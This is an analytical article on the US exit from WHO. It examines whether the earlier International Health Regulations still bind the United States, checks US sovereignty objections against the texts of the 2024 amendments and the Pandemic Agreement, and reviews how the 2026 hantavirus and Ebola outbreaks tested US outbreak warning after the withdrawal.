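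The contrary argument is that a state no longer bound by WHO's constitution might also no longer be bound by regulations adopted under it. Article 22 of the constitution brings regulations into force for "Members", and South Centre likewise explains that the IHR are binding because they were adopted under the constitution. The United States accepted the IHR as a member and has not sent the acceptance that Article 64 of the IHR requires of a non-member. One can also read the six-month exit as applying only to states that joined the IHR from outside WHO, as Palestine did. Either argument would explain why KFF was cautious on this point in 2024.

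The argument that the United States is still bound by the IHR seems stronger. The six-month exit is open to any "State not a Member of WHO which has become a party", which describes a former member as well as a state that never joined. If the IHR lapsed automatically when a country's WHO membership ended, that country could leave the outbreak alert system without telling anyone it had stopped reporting. That would be hard to reconcile with the IHR's stated goal of universal application. But no court or WHO body is known to have ruled on the question, and the text does not settle it.

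| View of US status | Do the earlier IHR bind it? | Can it leave the IHR? |
|---|---|---|
| It is still a WHO member | Yes | No exit clause applies to members |
| It has left WHO, and its acceptance of the IHR continues | Yes | Yes, on six months' notice |
| It has left WHO, and its IHR obligations lapsed with membership | No | No need; it would have to accept the IHR again to return |

The United States could thus leave the IHR more easily if it is right that it has left WHO. If WHO's members are right that it is still a member, no clause in the IHR would let it withdraw from the regulations.

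US officials have said little about the earlier rules. In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), Rubio and Kennedy said the amendments would have applied despite the US exit. Their remark supports the view that the IHR outlast membership, but less strongly than it first appears, because it was about the amendments and not the older text. The amendments were also due to take effect four months before the exit, so the government had a reason to reject them even if it thought all its IHR obligations would end with its membership.

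The US government could settle the matter with another short letter, either accepting the earlier IHR as a non-member or giving six months' notice of withdrawal from them. It appears to have done neither as of late November 2026.

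## The sovereignty objections and what the texts say

The US letter rejecting the 2024 amendments gave no reasons, but on 18 July 2025 the government published its reasons in a joint statement by Health Secretary Kennedy and Secretary of State Rubio, an HHS press release and a video by Kennedy. The claims that WHO could order lockdowns and that countries would have to adopt digital health documents are wrong. The complaint about misinformation has some basis in the text, and the US is right that the amendments bind a country that stays silent.

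### Lockdowns and travel restrictions

HHS claimed in its press release that the amended IHR "would give the WHO the ability to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions" and any other measures it saw fit. Under Article 15, the relevant clause, the Director-General's temporary recommendations in an emergency may include "health measures to be implemented by" states.

The IHR define a recommendation as "non-binding advice", as FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) pointed out, although "to be implemented" sounds like an order when read alone. Similarly, Article 24 requires governments to take practicable steps to make airlines and shipping companies comply with measures "recommended by WHO and adopted by the State Party". A government therefore has to apply WHO's advice to these companies only if it has adopted that advice.

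Most of Article 15 predates the 2024 amendments. It already covered people and cargo, and the amendments added pandemic emergencies and health products such as vaccines. The earlier version took effect for the United States in 2007, and rejecting the amendments did not remove it. If Article 15 let WHO order lockdowns, the United States would still be exposed to such orders under the older rules.

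Tedros replied on 23 July 2025 that WHO could not impose travel bans, lockdowns or vaccine mandates and did not want to. He said that whether countries follow its advice "has always been and always will be up to them". Burci, the former WHO legal counsel, told FactCheck.org that during the COVID-19 pandemic WHO did not recommend closing borders completely or locking down whole populations, and several governments did both anyway.

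Kennedy and Rubio's claim that the amendments create new authority over "pandemic declarations" was better supported. Article 12 now requires the Director-General to decide whether an emergency is also a pandemic emergency. Declaring a pandemic emergency gives WHO no power to order anything under the IHR, although it would have a consequence under the Pandemic Agreement.

### Vague terms and "potential" risks

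Kennedy and Rubio called the terminology "vague and broad" and feared responses focused on "political issues like solidarity". The press release also criticized "nebulous 'potential public health risks'", a phrase that appears in none of the clauses the Assembly changed. The closest match is the definition of a pandemic emergency, which covers a disease that has spread widely or is "at high risk" of doing so.

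The Director-General could therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. However, the definition sets four conditions, and an outbreak must meet all of them:

- wide spread among several countries, or a high risk of it;
- health systems that cannot cope, or a high risk of that;
- substantial social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it;
- a need for rapid, coordinated international action.

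Some reference to risk is hard to avoid in an alert system, because an alert that waited for the damage would come too late.

The complaint about solidarity is fairer. Article 3 now states that implementation of the IHR "shall promote equity and solidarity", but the amendments define neither word. In practice, the two terms mostly concern access to medicines and vaccines. Article 13 requires WHO to "work to remove barriers to" timely and equitable access during an emergency. WHO must assess what countries need, use or help set up distribution schemes, and help countries expand production if they ask. It may pass a manufacturer's product file to another government only with the manufacturer's consent.

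Those duties fall on WHO. States undertake to support its work "subject to applicable law and available resources", for example by encouraging companies to provide fair access and, "as appropriate", by disclosing relevant terms of their research contracts. A government that did very little could probably defend itself legally under these qualifications, but the vague wording also makes it easier for others to accuse it of ignoring the spirit of the rules.

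### Misinformation and free speech

Kennedy said the amendments "open the door to the kind of narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" seen during the pandemic. The joint statement, which HHS also published, warned more cautiously of "potentially stifling valuable scientific debate".

The wording the objectors had in mind is in Annex 1, which lists the capacities that every state "shall develop, strengthen and maintain". The European Commission's marked-up text shows that the list now includes "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation", at both the national level and the level below it. A state that accepts the amendments must therefore be able to respond to false health information.

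The annex does not define misinformation or name anyone to decide what counts as false. Nor does it mention deleting posts or punishing anyone, so a government could comply by publishing accurate information and answering rumours. The IHR also require "full respect for the dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms of persons". But the annex does not limit governments to educating the public, and a government that wanted to silence critics of its health policy could cite it as an excuse.

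The objection to the misinformation language has the best support of all the objections to specific wording, and other governments share the concern. Switzerland accepted the amendments with a reservation on misinformation. Italy complained at the United Nations in October 2026 that misinformation and related terms had no agreed definition, according to *153 Nations Just Voted for the Permanent Emergency* (Ji, 2026). Ji is an activist and was a plaintiff in a dismissed lawsuit against the Global Engagement Center, a US government office that countered foreign disinformation.

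The Swiss reservation also shows that the United States could have entered a reservation on this passage and accepted the rest, although other states would then have had a chance to object.

### Digital health documents

Kennedy and Rubio said that the revisions "compel countries to adopt digital health documents". But under Article 35, such documents "may be issued in non-digital format or digital format". Annex 6 still sets out how a clinician must sign and stamp a paper vaccination certificate.

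Ayelet Berman, a global health law expert at the National University of Singapore, told FactCheck.org that countries could keep using paper. She also found no provision for global health IDs, vaccine passports or a central medical database, all of which Kennedy had warned about in his video. HHS did not reply when FactCheck.org asked which provisions he meant.

The amendments give WHO the job of writing technical guidance on verifying paper and digital documents, in line with the IHR's rules on personal data. If most countries went digital, a traveller with a paper certificate might have more trouble at some borders. That would be an inconvenience, but it would result from other countries' choices, not from a duty in the IHR.

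### Rules that bind a silent state

The joint statement objected that the amendments were "set to become binding on the United States regardless of our withdrawal". It did not mention the Senate, but the press release quoted Senator Ron Johnson, who has promoted the No WHO Pandemic Preparedness Treaty Without Senate Approval Act. The House passed that bill in 2024.

The complaint is accurate, because the amendments would have bound the US without a signature or a vote if its government had done nothing. They also affect domestic law, since Article 4 requires states to set up the new national authority by, "as appropriate, adjusting their domestic legislative and/or administrative arrangements". The worry extends beyond the Trump administration. Most of the first eleven rejections came from governments that were waiting for a parliament or another domestic body to act.

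But the IHR did not prevent a Senate vote. The government had ten months to decide, and whether the President consults the Senate in that time is a matter of US law. The Bush administration accepted the rewritten IHR without a vote. Opt-in treaties do not guarantee a vote either. In Canada, a signed treaty normally goes before Parliament for at least 21 sitting days, but the cabinet decides whether to ratify it. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, complains about this process for the Pandemic Agreement.

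HHS also described the negotiations as "a rushed process lacking sufficient debate and public input". The working group met from November 2022 to May 2024, according to a document on IPEX, an information-sharing platform for European Union parliaments. It considered more than 300 proposals in eight sessions, as Think Global Health reported, and thirteen of the original proposals came from the United States. The word "rushed" fits only the end of the process, when governments were still negotiating several points during the week of the Assembly and so had little time to study the final wording before adopting it.

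### China and WHO's record during COVID-19

Kennedy and Rubio said that the amendments "fail to adequately address the WHO's susceptibility to the political influence and censorship", above all from China. This description of the text is largely right.

If a government hides an outbreak, WHO can still only offer to help assess it. The expert committee that advises the Director-General should include at least one person whom that government nominated. WHO now has a slightly stronger duty to tell other states what it knows, but only when the risk is large enough and after taking the government's views into account. The new implementation committee cannot punish anyone. Under these rules, a secretive government faces little more pressure than before.

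The obvious remedy would be to give WHO more power, such as a right to send investigators without consent, but that would conflict with the other US objections. Gostin, who helped draft the amendments, told FactCheck.org that Kennedy "can't have it both ways — condemning both enforcement powers and lack of enforcement". The amendments would also have slightly improved the rule on sharing information about an uncooperative state. By rejecting them, the United States keeps the older rule, under which WHO "may" share that information.

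The distrust of WHO itself has some basis. HHS's charge that WHO was slow to declare an emergency in early 2020 has support outside the administration. Think Global Health listed WHO's delayed evaluation of the outbreak among the reasons governments wanted to amend the IHR, along with member states' own failure to implement the rules.

Kennedy and Rubio went further in their January 2026 statement on the withdrawal. They said that WHO had "obstructed the timely and accurate sharing of critical information" and had followed an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests", but gave no example of either. They also blamed it both for "inactivity" and for "WHO-driven restrictions" that they said ruined small businesses. WHO could have been too slow at first and too strict later, but it is hard to hold it responsible for the harshest restrictions if, as Burci points out, some governments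 went beyond its advice.

### Advice that is hard to refuse

Kennedy conceded in his video that many of the amendments "are phrased to be non-binding", but added that "as a practical matter, it's hard for many countries to resist them". This practical argument is much better than the claim about orders.

When WHO declares an emergency and recommends measures, a government that takes a different course has to explain itself to its own press and opposition, and perhaps to trading partners. Officials who agree with WHO can use its advice in arguments with colleagues who do not. Berman acknowledged to FactCheck.org that ignoring the recommendations "could lead to international scrutiny/political backlash", and that they may shape how governments respond. Burci likewise said that WHO expects governments at least not to fall below the standard it recommends. American voters cannot remove the Director-General,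 so if he has misjudged one pandemic, it is reasonable to worry about his influence over the next, even if that influence has no legal force.

The argument also answers part of Gostin's criticism. WHO can be too weak to make a secretive government report an outbreak and still influence democracies, where journalists and opposition parties take up its advice. Kennedy's two complaints are consistent if he means that WHO's soft power works mainly on open societies.

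Concern about the influence of WHO's advice is a weaker reason for rejecting the 2024 amendments, because they add little to the power to advise that WHO already had under the older rules. WHO will publish its recommendations whether or not the United States is a member, and American doctors and state governments can still follow them. By leaving, the US government gave up much of its say over that advice.

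### The Pandemic Agreement

The separate Pandemic Agreement directly addresses the fear that WHO could give countries orders. Article 22 denies WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law, as quoted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. It also rules out any WHO power to require travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns, according to *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The 2024 amendments did not add a comparable sentence to the IHR. Adding one would have required little of the negotiators and might have prevented the claim that HHS made a year later.

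The agreement also leaves each state free to decide on it through its own procedures. The resolution adopting it recognises the "sovereign prerogative of each State" to consider it under its constitution (WHO, 2025). A committee of the Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day (UN Geneva, 2025). The United States was not officially present. Kennedy sent a video urging other countries to work with the US outside WHO, according to *Despite Deadly U.S. Neglect, WHO Members Choose Health and Justice*, a statement by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

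#### The 20 per cent target

The agreement's largest practical demand would fall on drug companies. During a pandemic emergency, those that join the scheme would offer WHO quick access to part of their current output of vaccines, treatments and tests, with a target of 20 percent. They would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of that share at affordable prices, as Rebel News reported from Article 12. The Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would trigger these commitments, so the new category could have more effect through the agreement than it has under the IHR.

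Companies would take on the obligation through contracts, and the agreement does not yet define who counts as a participating manufacturer. DW (2025), the German broadcaster, noted that companies based in the United States may not have to take part, since the US government is staying out. The 20 per cent target is therefore a modest threat to US sovereignty under the present text. The concern for poorer countries is that a scheme without US manufacturers would have fewer vaccines to share.

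#### Patents and know-how

The Biden administration also objected to strong intellectual property obligations during the negotiations, so this part of the US position predates the current administration. The last dispute in the talks was over Article 11, on technology transfer. Some countries wanted a way to compel access to manufacturing know-how in a crisis, and others insisted that sharing stay voluntary. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), published by the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports that the final session ran more than 24 hours without settling the matter. Negotiators reached a deal on 16 April 2025 by adding a footnote that defines the phrase "as mutually agreed".

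The result is close to what US negotiators had wanted, although the United States had left the talks three months earlier. Critics on the other side thought the agreement demanded too little. In *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026), Medicines Law & Policy regretted that the agreement contained no firm binding commitments to share intellectual property, technology and know-how, and said this was why the same issues had "come back to haunt" the talks on the annex. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the agreement a significant feat of cooperation but considered it flawed.

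#### The unfinished annex

States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, the disputed exchange of samples and genetic data for vaccines and other products. States can then start ratifying the agreement, which needs 60 ratifications, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional counterpart in the Americas.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, and the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that developing countries want binding contracts signed at the moment a user receives a sample. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September the talks were still stuck on basic matters, including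 the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that the co-chairs saw significant progress on access and benefit-sharing. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, with three more rounds between January and March. Even if negotiators meet that target, the agreement is unlikely to be in force before 2028 because it still needs signatures and 60 ratifications.

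The United States is negotiating its own arrangements with some African countries. Medicines Law & Policy warned that these could create a data-sharing route that the annex would not cover.

### The UN vote of October 2026

In September 2026 the United States also blocked a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that governments had expected to adopt by consensus. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by a vote of 153 to 3, with Argentina and Israel joining the United States in opposition and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining. *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (allAfrica) and *UNGA adopts pandemic declaration with 153 votes in favour* (The Tribune, India) both report this count.

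An August draft, the UN General Assembly's *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), welcomed both the Pandemic Agreement and the 2024 amendments. The US delegation objected to those references. It also objected to passages on sexual and reproductive health, to "harmful gender ideology" and to "the excessive and repetitive use of equity and its variants", according to Ji, who cites the UN's transcripts. Ji notes that the delegation did not mention the declaration's commitment to counter health misinformation, although free speech had been one of Kennedy's main complaints in 2025.

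New Zealand gave a reason closer to the sovereignty argument. It abstained to protect "sovereign decision-making on health", according to *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* in The Gold Report, a newsletter sympathetic to the US position. If the quotation is accurate, it supports the view that New Zealand refused the amendments in March for political reasons.

The vote was part of a wider pattern. Devex's *Countries adopt political declaration on diseases despite US pushback* reported that in late 2025 the United States opposed a non-binding declaration on chronic diseases, which the Assembly adopted anyway. That year its delegate dismissed a group of resolutions as "a globalist wish list", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. In 2026 the United States was one of three states to vote against a resolution that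 only set the theme and format of a meeting on universal health coverage. The United Nations' *General Assembly Decides Modalities for 2027 High-Level Meeting on Universal Health Coverage* records 141 votes in favour.

### Which objections could better drafting answer?

| Objection | What it concerns | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO could order lockdowns | The text, which HHS misread | An explicit denial, as in the Pandemic Agreement |
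| States must adopt digital documents | The text, which Kennedy and Rubio misread | Article 35 already leaves the choice to states |
| Vague terms | The text | Definitions of equity and solidarity |
| Control of speech | The text | A definition of misinformation and a limit on methods |
| Silence counts as consent | The opt-out rule | An opt-in rule, which would be slower |
| WHO defers to China | The institution | Power to investigate without consent |
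| Non-binding advice creates pressure | Any international duty, and even advice | Probably nothing |

Better drafting could address the first four objections, but it probably would not have changed the US decision. The Pandemic Agreement denies WHO any power over national law, binds only states that ratify it and leaves technology transfer to mutual agreement. The United States left the talks before negotiators finished the text, and in 2026 it objected even to a non-binding declaration that mentioned the agreement. The objections that seem to have mattered most concern WHO's record and the idea that "unelected global actors" should influence US policy at all.

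The administration still accepts some forms of cooperation. The US delegation said in September 2026 that it supported coordination through "bilateral, regional, non-governmental, private sector, and multi-sectoral engagement". The planned AI incident channel with China is a bilateral arrangement. The administration resists standing international bodies that can set expectations for the United States, and WHO would remain one however carefully its members worded the rules.

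## What stopped and what continued after the exit

The United States has stopped paying WHO and participating in its official bodies, but it still receives outbreak warnings. A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested the new arrangement in 2026. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of the hantavirus cases two days after WHO did. It learned of the Ebola outbreak nine days after Congolese officials had alerted WHO and one day before the public announcement. Leaving WHO may have contributed to the Ebola delay, but nobody has shown that it did.

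| Flow | Before January 2025 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory dues | About $111 million a year | Ended |
| Voluntary payments | About $570 million a year | Ended |
| US staff at WHO | Posted to Geneva and to WHO offices worldwide | Ended |
| Committees and working groups | Americans took part throughout | Officially ended |
| Contact between scientists | Routine | Continued informally, with restrictions |
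| Outbreak warnings | Through the IHR, and through US staff inside WHO | Continued, without the US staff inside WHO |
| Influenza samples and vaccine-strain meetings | CDC had a central role | Unclear |
| Laboratory networks with US funding | Several, in poorer countries above all | Shrank, by an uncertain amount |

### Money and WHO's cuts

By the US government's account, the United States paid WHO about $681 million a year in dues and voluntary contributions, so WHO lost nearly $1.4 billion from each two-year budget. WHO reported that its Assembly had approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, cut from $5.3 billion. The lost US money could account for the whole cut. However, Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) noted that other donors were also saving, so the US exit was probably the main cause but not the only one.

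The published staff figures look inconsistent because some measure the size of the workforce and others count departures. WHO had 9,457 staff in December 2024, its highest number in 15 years, according to Health Policy Watch. Think Global Health, citing a report by Tedros, put the workforce at 8,569 in 2025, a drop of nearly 10 percent. But by 13 March 2026 WHO had counted 2,507 departures, more than a quarter of the original workforce. WHO had abolished the posts of 1,232 of these people, and the others left for reasons such as retirement, early retirement or a move elsewhere, according to an Assembly document reported by Health Policy Watch. The gap between the two measures probably reflects departures in early 2026 and some new hiring.

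WHO also planned to merge its 76 departments into 34 and close some offices in rich countries, according to The Star's *World Health Organization scales back work after funding cuts* (2025). Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva* cited a letter to staff in which Tedros said he expected the Geneva headquarters to lose about 600 people. In September 2026 he denied that WHO was in crisis and said that no new wave of cuts was coming, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

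The cuts could impair outbreak warning by weakening WHO's emergency teams. An independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency work warned that the organisation might repeat its mistake after the 2008 financial crisis, when it gave such work lower priority. WHO has little room to move money around. Of $2.5 billion in pledges that it put towards its programme budget, donors had earmarked 92 percent for specific uses, and the rest was flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

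Even so, the alert system kept running. In 2025 WHO staff screened 224,000 pieces of information and found 116 major health events, 70 of which needed an immediate response, according to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026).

### Staff, committees and informal contact

Within days of President Trump's January 2025 order, a senior CDC official told the agency's staff to stop working with WHO. By the day of the exit a year later, HHS reported that it had withdrawn all US personnel from WHO, suspended or ended "hundreds" of joint activities and left all committees, leadership bodies and technical working groups. It said the government would from then on deal with WHO "solely in a limited fashion to effectuate our withdrawal".

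In practice, contact went further than that. During the hantavirus outbreak, WHO officials said CDC was sharing technical information, according to an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times as *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026). WHO also said that scientific collaboration had continued despite the withdrawal and that the two sides were in regular contact, according to NPR reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *Trump Cuts Expose Pandemic Flaws*. By mid-May the two agencies were working together on both outbreaks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 infected, 3 dead in hantavirus outbreak*.

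These contacts were limited. According to the Associated Press, the administration had at times restricted CDC scientists from talking to colleagues abroad. The physician Céline Gounder, a critic of the withdrawal, wrote that CDC employees could not co-author papers with WHO staff.

The collaboration therefore depends on what officials in Washington tolerate from month to month. A CDC scientist who calls a colleague in Geneva about a sick passenger has no formal arrangement to cite, and the January statement, taken literally, would forbid the call. Both sides have a strong reason to ignore such a policy in an emergency, but less reason to do so for routine work, such as a working group that meets for years to agree on laboratory methods.

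### Influenza and laboratory networks

The most practical questions about the exit concern influenza. National laboratories around the world send virus samples to a small number of WHO collaborating centres, including one at CDC in Atlanta. Experts from these centres meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next season's vaccines. In February 2025, a month after the US gave notice of withdrawal, CDC scientists still joined the meeting online.

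The government's announcement that it had left WHO's technical groups appears to cover the strain meetings too. It is unclear whether CDC has continued to take part informally since January 2026, or how many foreign samples still reach Atlanta. The United States can use the recommendations either way, because WHO publishes them. Without a seat at the meetings, it would lose its say in choosing strains and its early knowledge of the evidence, and WHO would lose the work of one of its strongest laboratories.

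The evidence that laboratory funding stopped is firmer. In March 2025 Tedros warned that a network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories, which only the United States had funded, faced imminent shutdown. He was appealing for money at the time, and his warning does not establish how many laboratories later closed or cut their testing. In Congo, people who had worked on US programmes described losses in more detail after the Ebola outbreak began. Most of those losses came from cuts to foreign aid, a separate decision from leaving WHO.

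### The hantavirus cruise

The cruise ship *MV Hondius* was carrying about 150 people, 28 of them US residents, when passengers began to fall ill with Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people. It spreads poorly, but it kills around 40 percent of patients who develop the severe lung disease it can cause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 April | The ship leaves Ushuaia, Argentina |
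| 11 April | A Dutch passenger dies of an unidentified illness |
| 24 April | Some passengers leave the ship at Saint Helena, a British island, and travel on to about a dozen countries |
| 2 May | Laboratory testing in South Africa points to hantavirus; the UK's IHR focal point notifies WHO of the cluster |
| 4 May | CDC learns of seven cases and three deaths |
| 6 May | Doctors in Zurich find a case after a WHO warning; CDC makes its first public statement |
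| 8 May | CDC sends its first alert to US doctors |
| 10 May | The ship reaches Tenerife; 18 US residents fly to a quarantine unit in Nebraska |
| 2 July | WHO declares the outbreak over |

The 4 May date comes from CDC. *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel* (Naqvi, Choi, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the day CDC was notified, although the paper's summary does not name the sender.

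The sender was probably WHO. It warned 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Hantavirus at Sea* lists the United States among 12 countries to which those passengers travelled. Gounder wrote that Argentina also sent passenger lists to each person's home country through the IHR focal points. By either route, the United States would have received the news through the IHR, whose latest amendments it had rejected.

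Someone was evidently also passing US patient information to WHO more than three months after the declared exit. WHO's count of 11 cases on 13 May included an American with one positive and one negative test, according to *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026), a WHO notice reposted by The Katy News. WHO took the case off its list two days later.

#### Did the exit slow the response?

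The longest delay affected every country. The first passenger died three weeks before the UK notified WHO, and by then the passengers who got off at Saint Helena had scattered. Ten of the 28 US residents had left the ship before laboratories confirmed the virus aboard. US membership would not have shortened the delay, because the ship's doctors and the governments along its route did not yet know what the disease was.

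CDC heard two days after WHO did. Most other governments have not published when they heard, but Swiss doctors found their case on 6 May after a WHO notice, so the United States does not seem to have heard later than other governments.

The avoidable delay came later, inside the United States. CDC alerted doctors four days after learning of the cluster, and its alert, *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026), drew on WHO's dates and case counts. Axios' *Hantavirus response raises readiness concerns* (2026) reports that local officials in New York learned about their three returning passengers from a press release. By contrast, an HHS official said the department had notified Texas, California, Georgia and Virginia, and Arizona heard from CDC.

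Tom Frieden, who ran CDC under President Obama, said that the United States had gone from leading global health security to "watching from the sidelines". He compared the response to the hantavirus outbreak on the *Hondius* with February 2020, when CDC sent staff to the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with COVID-19 aboard in Japan, and published data that other countries relied on. A WHO officer, two Dutch doctors and a European Union expert boarded the *Hondius*. Straight Arrow News' *How a changing CDC is handling the hantavirus outbreak* reports that CDC did not send a team aboard and that its staff met the Americans in the Canary Islands.

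The White House replied that HHS and CDC had immediately brought in leading experts, and that WHO officials had praised US involvement. US health departments followed 88 people for 42 days and none fell ill, which partly supports the administration. But the virus spreads so poorly that a slower response might have had the same result.

Most of what critics objected to has little to do with WHO membership. A government outside WHO can still alert its own doctors on the day it gets the news. Layoffs are a likelier explanation for the slowness. The Associated Press reported that the administration had dismissed thousands of CDC employees, including members of the programme that inspects ships. The United States may well have lost its old place in the investigation because of the exit, although a Dutch-flagged ship would have been largely a Dutch responsibility in any case.

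### Ebola in Congo

The Ebola outbreak was a much harder test. By August it had 4,200 confirmed cases and more than 1,900 deaths, and it was growing faster than any before it (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, Associated Press).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak probably begins, according to later genetic sequencing |
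| 24 April | The earliest patients then known seek care in Ituri, a province in the north-east |
| 5 May | Congolese officials alert WHO to a cluster of unexplained deaths; at least 50 people have died |
| 13 May | Congo sends rapid response teams |
| 14 May | CDC learns of the outbreak |
| 15 May | Laboratory tests confirm Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola; Congo declares an outbreak |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |

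The dates for late April to 13 May come from Straight Arrow News' *How Congo's latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*. Satish Pillai, CDC's Ebola incident manager, gave the 14 May date at a press conference, according to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026), an NPR story.

#### From February to 5 May

Health workers in Congo took more than two months to recognise that something unusual was happening. Doctors mistook early cases for malaria or typhoid. Their tests were for the more common type of Ebola, so samples had to travel more than 600 miles to the capital, Kinshasa, and some spoiled on the way. Fighting in Ituri slowed everything.

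WHO itself had no warning in this period, so US membership would not have helped, but US aid might have. The Trump administration had closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which used to help move samples from remote areas to laboratories. The International Rescue Committee, an aid group, went from covering five health zones in Ituri to two, according to HPPR's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026), also an NPR story. Aid workers are often the only people in a conflict zone who would report a cluster of strange deaths. Total humanitarian funding in Congo fell from over $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in 2025.

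A senior State Department official denied any effect, saying that no USAID person or programme in the region "would have detected this" (Kent and Hansler, 2026, *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, CNN). That is hard to reconcile with what USAID's former health director in Congo said, that the agency had supported moving samples out of Ituri and once paid for a plane. But she left the post in 2023, and nobody can show that her programme would have been running in the right place in early 2026.

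Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official and a critic of the cuts, said it was difficult to be certain they had caused the late detection. The cuts probably delayed detection somewhat, but a rare virus in a war zone would have been slow to detect anyway.

#### From 5 to 14 May

The exit could plausibly have mattered during the nine days when WHO knew about the deaths and CDC apparently did not. Before 2025 the United States had staff inside WHO who might have mentioned such a cluster to colleagues at home within a day. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, said the agency used to be "like the first or second call for many of these things".

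The delay could have causes other than the exit. The 5 May message was about unexplained deaths, and such clusters do not always lead to international calls. WHO's confidentiality rules may also have kept other governments waiting just as long. If several of them heard before 14 May, the case against the exit would be strong, but the dates on which they were told do not appear to be public.

CDC also had its own office in Congo, with 25 to 30 staff, and roughly 100 more people in Uganda. The administration wants to rely on direct ties like these in place of WHO, but CDC did not get earlier news through them either. Pillai attributed the delay to conditions in Ituri. NPR's reporters found the reason for the late notice unclear, and it remains so.

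The United States moved quickly after 14 May. CDC assigned hundreds of people to the response, and the State Department announced funding for up to 50 clinics. It also mobilised about $23 million through the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, so the government was still willing to send money through the UN, though not through WHO.

### What the United States put in WHO's place

#### Bilateral agreements

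The America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025 is the US government's main substitute for WHO membership. KFF describes it as resting on agreements with individual countries, which must contribute more of their own money over time as US aid declines. About 30 agreements were in place in May 2026, according to the Associated Press, and they cover information sharing, public health support and the use of American technology.

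An agreement with one government can set terms for samples or data that 196 states would never accept together in a global treaty, and the United States can choose partners in places where outbreaks are most likely. The Ebola response showed some of these advantages, since CDC could send experts at the request of a health ministry it already worked with. However, CNN reported that the administration was reducing its total health aid to Congo and Uganda. KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026) compared the proposed five-year US funding for both countries with past aid.

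The harder problem with bilateral agreements is coverage. People exposed to the *Hondius* patients were in 33 countries, and the UK had to send only one notice through WHO. With bilateral agreements alone, the UK would have had to contact every government separately, or the United States would have needed an agreement with whichever country detected the problem, such as the UK or South Africa. Gostin has opposed the withdrawal from the start, but the *Hondius* case supports what he told the Associated Press, that "one-on-one deals with countries here and there" could not cover a global crisis.

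#### A separate surveillance system

In February 2026 the Washington Post reported that administration officials had proposed spending $2 billion a year to replace the disease surveillance the United States had through WHO. That is about three times what the country used to pay WHO for all its work, including surveillance. The plan's supporters could argue that Washington would control the new system and would not have to trust WHO's judgement of a country like China. But other governments would still have to let the system collect data on their territory. It is not clear whether the White House or Congress has accepted the proposal.

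#### States that joined WHO's network

As the federal government left WHO, some US states joined WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. The network's members are institutions such as laboratories, universities and health agencies, so a state health department can join without the federal government. California announced in January 2026, a day after the exit took effect, that it had joined, and Illinois followed in February.

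Membership gives a state health department outbreak updates from WHO and a way to offer experts abroad. It would have helped somewhat during the hantavirus outbreak, when local officials complained that they had heard too little from Washington. But a state cannot become a party to the IHR or notify WHO on behalf of the country. If California doctors found a dangerous new virus, the formal notice would still have to come from HHS.

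### Is the new arrangement better for the United States?

HHS promised on the day of the exit that the United States would keep leading global health "independently", by dealing with partners directly and spending its money efficiently. The administration can fairly point out that the country saves about $681 million a year, still learns of outbreaks, and can put conditions on its aid that WHO would not have imposed. It can also point out that no US resident is known to have caught Andes virus in the cruise outbreak.

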